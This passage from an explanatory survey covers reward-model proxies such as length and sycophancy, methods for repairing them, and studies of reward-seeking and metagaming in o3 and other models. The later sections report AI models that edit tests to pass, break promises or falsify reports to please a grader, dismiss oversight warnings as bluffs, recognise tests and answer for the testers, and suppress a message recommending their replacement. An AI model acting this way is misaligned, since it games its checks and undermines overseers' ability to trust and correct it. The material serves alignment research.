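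Robotics offers another direct test, because researchers there can compare the learned reward with the true one. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* edits the robot's beliefs before asking questions, so that the questions focus on features the demonstrations left undetermined. It keeps the estimates for features the person taught well, resets beliefs to complete uncertainty for features taught poorly, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Standard active methods keep the errors from the demonstrations and use their first questions to correct them.

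In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when the robot could ask only a few questions. The robot also told people which features to focus on when they compared two movements. In a user study, the new starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other.

Resetting a learner's beliefs would address the weakness of expected information gain when the learner has settled on a proxy. A designer could in principle reset a reward model's beliefs about length wherever its past comparisons never put length and quality in conflict. But the robot had a short list of named features, such as its distance from a person or a laptop, and a language model helped it discard the irrelevant ones. The thousands of numbers inside a reward model have no names, so the designer would first have to work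 out which combination of them represents length.

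## Reward models that favour length and flattery

Researchers have already identified several proxies that reward models use. Two of the best documented are answer length and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Once designers know a proxy, they can write examples that separate it from the intended goal, without having to search a pool for them.

### How the two proxies get in

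Reward models' bias towards length starts with people's slight preference for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including an estimate from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). In that estimate, the rule "prefer the longer answer" agreed with 57.1% of human choices in data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, and 57.7% in another dataset, PRISM.

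Training a language model on the resulting reward can magnify a skew of this size. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 57% chance of winning a comparison corresponds to a reward gap of 0.28. Suppose a reward model learns to add 0.28 for every extra 100 words. This bonus hardly matters when two answers are similar in length, but a language model that pads its answers by 500 words gains 1.4, enough to win about 80% of comparisons with equally good unpadded answers.

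A reward model can learn sycophancy in a similar way. If users are usually right, agreeing with them usually goes together with being accurate, and only examples where the user is wrong separate the two. But the labels are less reliable here. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A labeller who shares the user's mistake will choose the flattering answer, so someone has to check the facts.

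Training can also produce flattery without preference labels. The same review describes an experiment in which fine-tuning five models on warmer conversations made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

### High accuracy on the wrong features

A reward model can do well on held-out data and still have learned a proxy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) showed this in simulated robot tasks, where the learned reward could be compared with the true one. Some rewards fitted to pairwise comparisons predicted held-out comparisons almost perfectly, but agents trained on them performed badly. Training led the agents into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

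Noisy labels, missing information about the agent's surroundings, and irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the right ones all made the problem worse. The held-out comparisons could not expose the error because they came from the same source as the training comparisons.

### Writing the pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method called Crome that has a language model write the missing comparisons. Moya and colleagues had to know that emojis were the proxy before they could build their ties. Crome's designers need only a list of what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and a language model supplies that too. The method has five steps:

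1. Ask a language model which attributes determine the quality of answers to a question.
2. Have it rewrite an existing answer so that one of those attributes gets better or worse and everything else changes as little as possible. An improved version should beat the original, and the original should beat a worsened version.
3. Take pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attach each pair to an unrelated question. Label the result a tie.
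4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. Train a reward model on the original comparisons and the new pairs together.

The third step is needed because a rewrite seldom changes only one thing. Making an explanation clearer may also make it longer, so the better answer is again the longer one. Suppose both explanations are about photosynthesis, and the question is then changed to how to renew a passport. Neither explanation answers the new question, so they are equally bad, though one is still longer. A reward model that still prefers the longer one has made a mistake.

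For a tie, the training loss is

L = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores and σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first one wins. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A gap of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.13.

The fourth step is a form of active selection. Because the designers know each pair's label from how it was written, they can find the pairs on which a reward model is confidently wrong. Uncertainty sampling would skip these pairs.

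Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the pairs. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons using answers written for other questions. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares two answers directly.

| Method | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
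|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Crome | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

Crome's lead over RRM was smaller, at 2 points, when the same Gemma model scored each answer separately, as most reward models do. On difficult chat, that version of Crome was 3.3 points behind RRM.

reWordBench tests surface features more directly by altering questions and answers without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome did better on 21 of its 23 kinds of alteration. Crome still did better when the pairs were generated by the smaller, openly available Gemma 3 27B instead of Gemini, scoring 67.9% on reWordBench, against 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training.

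Crome also did better than RRM at choosing answers. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties.

The ties contributed to these results, because every version of Crome with ties outperformed the version with only improved and worsened answers. But a network could satisfy the ties about unrelated questions by learning that irrelevant answers are equally bad, while still favouring length among relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues also tried a second kind of tie, in which both answers address the question. A language model rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. The version with these ties did best on reWordBench, although the one with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The second kind of tie relies on the rewritten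 answer being as good as the better one, which the researchers acknowledge is only approximately true.

With Crome, the designer therefore needs a list of the attributes that matter instead of a list of proxies. If the language model leaves out an attribute, no training pair will cover it. If the model is biased towards flattering answers, some of its supposed improvements may be flattery.

### Separating the features inside the model

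In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present CausalRM, which changes the reward model but not the comparisons. An ordinary reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers and calculates the reward from all of them. CausalRM first divides that information into a "causal" part, meant to hold whatever determines quality, and a "non-causal" part, meant to hold things like length and flattery. It then calculates the reward from only the causal part.

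Four pressures in training are supposed to produce this division:

- The causal part must predict which answer people preferred.
- A penalty on the amount of information in the causal part discourages it from keeping anything unnecessary.
- A second predictor tries to guess people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the predictor fail.
- The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original numbers, so the model can't simply discard information.

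Yang and colleagues report that their method makes reward models more accurate and improves the language models trained with them, on both mathematics and dialogue. They also report that the reward models are less sensitive to length and sycophancy. The method doesn't need a list of proxies or new labels.

However, these pressures sort information by whether it predicts the labels, not by whether it makes an answer good. Suppose the better answer is longer in every comparison. Length then predicts people's preferences perfectly, so the third pressure pushes it out of the non-causal part and the fourth prevents the model from losing it, which leaves only the causal part. The second pressure may still help in realistic data, where length predicts preferences only weakly and may not be worth keeping. But when the better answer is never the shorter one, rearranging the model cannot provide the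 evidence needed to separate length from quality. Crome's pairs can, because they contain new information about which answer should win.

### Where a repair is tested, and where it acts

Both methods target many proxies at once. Developers more often fix a single proxy they have noticed, for example by subtracting a penalty for length, and then check on a fixed set of answers that the reward no longer depends on that proxy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a reward model can pass this check even when the fix has failed.

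They distinguish two collections of answers. The *audit distribution* is the fixed set on which developers measure the reward model. The *policy-induced distribution* is what the language model writes after training on the repaired reward. In the usual form of training, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the model before training, R is the reward, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. The result depends on the reward and on which answers the original model tends to write, but an audit on a fixed set doesn't measure those tendencies.

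Suppose a reward model adds up accuracy and two proxies, length and confidence, with a weight of 1 each, although only accuracy matters. Each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average before training. In the original model's answers, length correlates at −0.5 with confidence, because longer answers contain more hedging, and at +0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, training raises each feature's average by its own weight plus the other weights multiplied by their correlations with it.

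| Average after training | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Length removed from the reward | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The original reward raises confidence by 1 through the weight on confidence and lowers it by 0.5 through the weight on length, because longer answers hedge more. When the reward for length is removed, confidence rises by the full 1, and accuracy falls from 1.3 to 1.0 because longer answers were somewhat more accurate. An audit of the reward would find nothing wrong, since the weight on length is now zero and the weight on confidence is still 1, but the language model has become more confident and less accurate.

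### Six outcomes, and a score that cannot separate them

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by what happens to the true reward and to the other proxies in the trained model's answers.

| True reward | Other proxies unchanged | Another proxy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No practical effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

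They add a separate label for repairs whose outcome depends on which audit set the developers used to build them. For instance, a length correction fitted to human judgements may fall in a different cell of the table from one fitted to those of an AI judge.

Any change in the second proxy counts as "substitution", although the name suggests an increase. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5 in the example, removing length would lower confidence from 1.5 to 1.0, and this would still count. A developer should therefore check the direction of the change as well as the label.

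Their main theorem states that no score calculated on the audit distribution can reliably tell successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even for a score that uses the true reward of every audited answer. The proof keeps the audit set, the rewards and the repair the same and changes only the original language model. Four versions of the example above do the same job:

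| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Everything in the audit is identical in the four cases, so every score is too. Adding more questions or features to the audit would not help.

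An audit can still be a useful guide, even though the theorem rules out certainty. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance when picking the best of several answers, and 0.61 with performance after reinforcement learning. The proof also applies only when the audited answers come from somewhere other than the original language model. If they come from that model, developers can reweight them by exp(R/β) to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the original model rarely writes, which is when a proxy is most likely to cause trouble.

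A second theorem is that developers can classify the outcome by measuring the true reward and every other proxy in the trained model's answers, with and without the repair. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it assumes that developers can measure the true reward and have a complete list of proxies. If the list is incomplete, they can conclude only that the repair didn't shift the proxies they measured.

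### Shorter answers, more confidence, fewer correct

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on a standard reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 from each answer's reward for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) it contained. They ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps.

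| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy about where they started, so the penalty caused the later changes. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the repair had worked.

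The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that it led the language model to substitute confidence for length. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 points with no penalty to 43 points with the largest one. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence in the trained model's answers. They also used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

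Sycophancy, measured by how often the language model abandoned an answer when a user questioned it, did not change significantly. In an earlier experiment cited in the study, a similar length penalty in other language models left a different problem, excessive refusals. It is therefore hard to predict which proxy will cause problems after another is corrected.

### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction for length, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). The correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length across answers to many prompts, then subtracts the curve from the scores. Averaged over five reward models, this reduced the absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

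But a language model has to choose between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The overall curve can show a different pattern because it also reflects differences between prompts, some of which call for longer answers. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers, an automatic judge that adjusts for length preferred the new picks for two reward models and the old ones for two, with no clear difference for the fifth. With one of the reward models, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

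Another published method did better. It removes the direction in the reward model's internal representations that best separates long answers from short ones. This reduced the correlation between reward and length within prompts for all five reward models, and improved the selection of answers for four of them.

They then examined 30 published repairs and found that none had the evidence needed to certify success. With five of the repairs, the true reward fell in at least one setting, counting the retests they ran themselves. Studies of another 12 reported better results from the trained language model but did not track enough of the other proxies. Studies of the remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on the true reward in a trained model's answers.

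Crome is among the twelve. Lamparth and colleagues note that a language model trained with it wrote slightly shorter answers and won more comparisons, and that using it to pick answers raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Neither result suggests a serious problem, but nobody reported how confidence or sycophancy changed in those answers. Many of the twelve may be real improvements, since lack of a certificate is not evidence of failure.

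### Length is partly content

A repair can also fail because the supposed proxy is part of what people want. A complete answer to a complicated question has to be longer than a partial one, so some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information. Lamparth and colleagues accept that no repair should remove all of that correlation.

Balancing the data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones can make a reward model less accurate. In one study, this lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. In another, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), it more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. That study instead let the weight on length vary with the prompt. A judge preferred the resulting language model to the uncorrected one by 37% to 28%, with the rest ties, although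 its answers were shorter on average.

It helps to divide length into content and padding. Suppose that quality is the number of relevant facts and each sentence contains either one fact or none:

| Answer | Relevant facts | Sentences | Reward for facts | Reward for facts, minus 1 per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Full | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Padded | 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

The penalty correctly ranks the padded answer last, but it makes the full answer no better than the brief one. Comparing brief answers with full ones can't show whether a labeller values facts or length, but the other two comparisons can. The full and padded answers are equally long, so a labeller who prefers the full one must be responding to its facts. The brief and padded answers contain the same facts, so labelling them a tie trains the reward model to ignore padding. A designer who dislikes padding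 can instead label the brief one better.

Penalising all agreement to reduce sycophancy would make a language model contradict users even when they are right. The useful pairs of examples keep the answer's tone the same and vary whether the user is right.

### Drawing the pairs again

Comparison pairs written once, before training, can become less useful as the language model changes. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of direct preference optimization in which the reward implied by training correlated weakly with length on the original comparisons but substantially on the trained model's answers. Adding a length penalty made the answers shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings, length still explained between 19% and 37% of the variation in the implied reward on those answers.

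Correlations between proxies can also differ between settings, and the worked example shows that their sign determines how correcting for one proxy affects the other. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. In data like these, a length penalty could favour flattery. But they also cite work in which language models trained to exploit either length or sycophancy increased both, so a length penalty there might reduce flattery.

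A developer therefore has to measure the correlations in the current model's answers and choose new pairs accordingly. One way to do this would be:

1. Train the language model briefly on the current reward, or have the reward model pick the best of many answers.
2. Measure several proxies in the results, at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with accuracy on questions that have known answers.
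3. Write pairs from those results that set each proxy against quality while holding the other proxies roughly constant.
4. Retrain the reward model, then repeat the measurements on newly written answers.

In the worked example, the third step would include a hedged correct answer and a confident wrong one of the same length. D-optimal design could help balance the set, so that the longer answer isn't always the more hedged one.

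Lamparth and colleagues advise testing repairs on what the trained model writes, and the first two steps and the last follow this advice. They also recommend at least two different starting models, since the same reward can affect each differently. DeepMind's online method already uses fresh answers, and adding deliberately written pairs would cover any proxy on the list that all the method's heads share. A proxy that nobody has thought to measure could still grow from one round to the next.

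## Tests that separate the intended goal from pleasing the grader

Developers who don't know which proxy a model has learned can pay people to search for its failures, then retrain the model on those failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this on a classifier that screened the output of a story-writing model and had to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on these passages and on automatic paraphrases of them. They also used examples that contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

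Retraining made the classifier harder to fool but did not eliminate its failures. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44. Retraining made no visible difference on ordinary story continuations, where the original and final classifiers each missed 2 injuries out of 2,447.

These figures are weak evidence of what the classifier had learned to look for. It might have missed an injury because it was looking for violent words or because it did not understand the sentence, and we can't use the time an attacker needs to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. The classifier probably also had no representation of the people labelling its examples. A frontier language model may have one, so it could learn a different proxy, which is to produce whatever the labeller rewards.

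### A proxy that follows the label

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research study reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

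In CoinRun, designers could separate the coin from the right-hand wall by moving the coin, because the reward moved with it. They can't separate the intended goal from the grader's approval in this way, because the grader's verdict is the reward. Suppose one model pursues the intended goal and another predicts the grader perfectly and does whatever it rewards:

| Grader's verdict on a new example | Model with the intended goal | Reward-seeking model | Effect of training |
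|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards the right action | Acts rightly, gets the reward | Acts rightly, gets the reward | Favours neither |
| Rewards a wrong action by mistake | Acts rightly, gets no reward | Acts wrongly, gets the reward | Favours reward-seeking |

Pursuing the intended goal never earns more reward than correctly predicting what the grader will reward and doing that. Correcting the grader's errors stops training from favouring reward-seeking but does not penalise it, because both goals then earn the same reward. A reward-seeker can lose reward by mispredicting the grader, but it can learn to predict the grader better. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that the standard remedy for a proxy, adding training examples where it conflicts with the goal, will work here.

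### Changing what a model believes

A test can still separate the two models if it changes what they believe the grader rewards while the right action stays the same. The model with the intended goal should carry on as before, and the reward-seeker should change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues change the beliefs with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents written as if some false claim were true. Their method has four steps:

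1. Choose a feature of Python code that makes no difference to whether the code is right, such as whether it builds lists with compact expressions called comprehensions or with explicit loops.
2. Describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards one option and another party prefers the other. A language model expands this into about 4,600 documents for each party, including news articles, memos and academic papers.
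3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and compare how often they use each option.

The documents describe only what each party likes, not how AI models behave, because a model might just imitate the behaviour it had read about.

The second party is there because of a problem in early trials, which used documents about one party at a time. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the regulation and started writing comprehensions. In the same way, a model that wants to serve users might reasonably infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Setting the parties against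 each other rules this out, although it means that the right action no longer stays quite the same, since what users want now changes too. It changes in the opposite direction from the grader's reward, so the possible motives still predict different results:

| What the model follows | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
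| The grader | Comprehensions | Loops | Positive |
| The users | Loops | Comprehensions | Negative |
| Its own habits | No change | No change | Zero |

The gap is a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions and p₂ is how often the second does. Using log-odds makes results comparable between a feature the model uses half the time and one it nearly always uses.

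To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, because the original model already favoured the grader and training did move it towards users. That explanation is reasonable, but the method still did not give the expected result in every test on models whose goals were known.

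### More training, more attention to the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) in all six possible pairs, with three features of code and both directions of preference. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

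Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 in all three comparisons. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. Results on individual sets of tasks were more mixed. For example, on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader's gap over users had grown was only 0.17.

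Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers ran a similar test on honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

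| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model that kept its promise 91% of the time would look fairly trustworthy in an ordinary honesty test. The late checkpoint reached that rate only when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and in that case its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying regulatory reports.

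Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents in which the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, and nearly all the change came from documents that taught the opposite belief. One would expect this if the model had already learned from training that graders reward finished tasks. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they drew the model's attention to honesty in general.

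Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already formed the impression that the Kimi model had developed a weaker tendency to cheat. These results are better evidence for the method than those from the three models trained to please a party, because Højmark and colleagues were not involved in training these two.

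### Whether the beliefs took hold

A small gap in the early checkpoint could mean that it had a weaker tendency to please the grader, or that it made less use of the documents. Every checkpoint recalled the documents well when asked directly, but later checkpoints mentioned them more often in their reasoning during coding tasks. Among the longest stretches of reasoning on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% in the early checkpoint to 11% in the late one.

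To allow for this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The overall gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison with the grader. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, and none on several, so the check is based on very little data.

The models also recalled the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's. In one transcript, the late checkpoint used single quotes because it recalled that the grader liked them but did not recall that the leadership liked double quotes, so it did not deliberately overrule its developers. In a transcript from the promise test, it recalled both preferences and chose the grader's. The researchers regard selective recall as a symptom of reward-seeking, since the models they trained to please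 one party also recalled that party's preferences best. That is plausible, but it means the gap measures both attention to the grader and willingness to side with it.

A null result would be even harder to interpret. The researchers needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the documents had failed. Also, the evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single training run.

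### Models that notice the test

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier. Højmark and colleagues tried this, and both the early and late o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader. But the shift did not consistently grow with training, and small changes in wording could reverse the result. With the preferences in the user's message, the later model GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. When the researchers added one line that tends to make models wonder what a task is really testing, these figures fell to −9 and −5. In some of its reasoning, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict as a test and chose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

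OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a model has been given, such as hidden tests or someone reading its reasoning. A model can metagame without seeking reward, for example by working out what a grader wants and then ignoring it. During o3's capabilities training, the share of answers on alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

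Later safety training had uneven effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of answers to 58.3%. On a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test of falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether this last improvement came about because the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or because it had stopped writing its metagaming down.

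Training the beliefs into a model avoids the most obvious clue, since the test prompt then contains no conflict. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model doubted the invented facts. They found one, in which a model wondered whether the grading information was a red herring. The search could detect only doubts a model expressed, and a more capable model might notice the implanted beliefs without mentioning them.

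### Approval as an end or as a means

A model might seek approval for its own sake, which the literature calls terminal reward-seeking. Or it might seek approval instrumentally, to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. The instrumental kind is more worrying, because such a model has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they can no longer affect what it cares about. Højmark and colleagues' test does not distinguish the two, since both kinds follow the grader while it can still affect what they care about.

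*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, an online post about the same o3 training run, shows why the model's own reasoning isn't enough to establish whether it is pursuing the intended goal or trying to please the grader. The test gave the model a direct instruction and a hint that disobeying it would earn a reward. Late in training, the model followed hints labelled "reward", "score" or "grade", but not hints labelled "cost" or "loss". It sometimes followed hints even when the prompt called this misaligned or warned that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some cases, its reasoning came to dismiss the warning as a bluff.

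In the comments on the post, one reader argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would be unlikely to cheat so openly, because that would give it away. Someone replied that such a model could reasonably expect that a trick in a toy problem wouldn't lead to serious retraining. It might also have picked up reward-seeking as a habit that had worked well for it. Both accounts fit the behaviour, and the model's reasoning was so long and convoluted that it could be read almost any way.

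A test that separates the two motives would instead have to change what the model believes the grader can do to it. If a model learned that a certain grader's scores would never affect its training or deployment, an instrumental reward-seeker should stop trying to please that grader, while a terminal one should continue. The difficulties with implanted beliefs would apply here too, and the model would have to believe something quite unusual about its own situation.

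### Twelve factors at once

Changing one belief at a time tests one suspected motive precisely. When researchers suspect many causes, they can vary all of them together, as agricultural statisticians have long done with seed, soil and fertiliser. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applied this approach to unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that a model takes by itself against people's wishes or norms. In one of its 11 scenarios, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

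The researchers varied 12 factors. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as whether its goals conflict with people's, whether someone plans to replace it, and whether a person will review its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text. Each factor had two to eight values, giving about 7.4 million combinations per scenario, which is too many to test. The researchers therefore set each factor randomly and independently in every run. Runs with and without a goal conflict then have, on average, the same mix of the other factors, so the researchers could estimate all 12 effects from one set of runs.

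They estimated the effects with a logistic regression:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is the baseline for a given model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one factor's current value. If a goal conflict adds 0.69, it doubles the odds, which would raise a rate of 5% to about 10%, or 50% to 67%. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models. They used a simple form of active selection, taking more samples from the model-scenario pairs where they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

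To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much better the regression fitted the data with the strategic factors alone (A), with the non-strategic ones alone (B) and with all 12 (C). The strategic share is

(A − B + C) / 2C

If the improvements were 60, 50 and 100, the strategic factors would add 60 when included first and 50 when included last. The average is 55, so their share is 55%. In the real data, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%. The share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

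Among the strategic factors, stated goals and goal conflicts had the most consistent effects. In 92% of the cases where their effect was large, they increased unsanctioned behaviour. More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts, especially Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. This may be less worrying than it sounds, since in the scenario with the largest effect, those models often failed to send an urgent email because they stopped to ask the user for clarification.

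In tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, telling models whether a person would review their actions had a small and inconsistent effect. This is weak evidence against reward-seeking, because the models had been released and so had presumably had safety training. The information about oversight was also in the prompt, where a model may overlook or disbelieve it. And a model can't infer what a reviewer will reward just from being told that there will be a review. These reasons may also explain why the effect was small here when beliefs about the grader had a large effect in o3.

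The regression is also limited in detecting strategy because it adds up the effects of the factors, with no terms for combinations. A calculating model might misbehave only when it both has a conflicting goal and expects no review. The regression would show this as two moderate, separate effects, making it hard to distinguish from a model that reacts a little to each factor. Factorial experiments can estimate such combinations, and the random design would allow it, but rare behaviour would require many more samples.

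Järviniemi and colleagues' first scenarios produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. If researchers do this with a threat to the model always present, then remove the threat, the behaviour will probably decline even if the threat was irrelevant, because they tuned every other detail with the threat in place. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes the comparison between factors fairer, but the scenarios were still selected to provoke bad behaviour. The Claude 4.5 models also often mentioned that they might be in a test, which makes their results harder to apply to ordinary use.

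### When a test becomes training

Developers who find that a model follows the grader will want to train it not to. The simplest way would be to reward a small gap on the test, but the test then becomes another grader, and a reward-seeker can satisfy it by learning when to ignore implanted information about graders.

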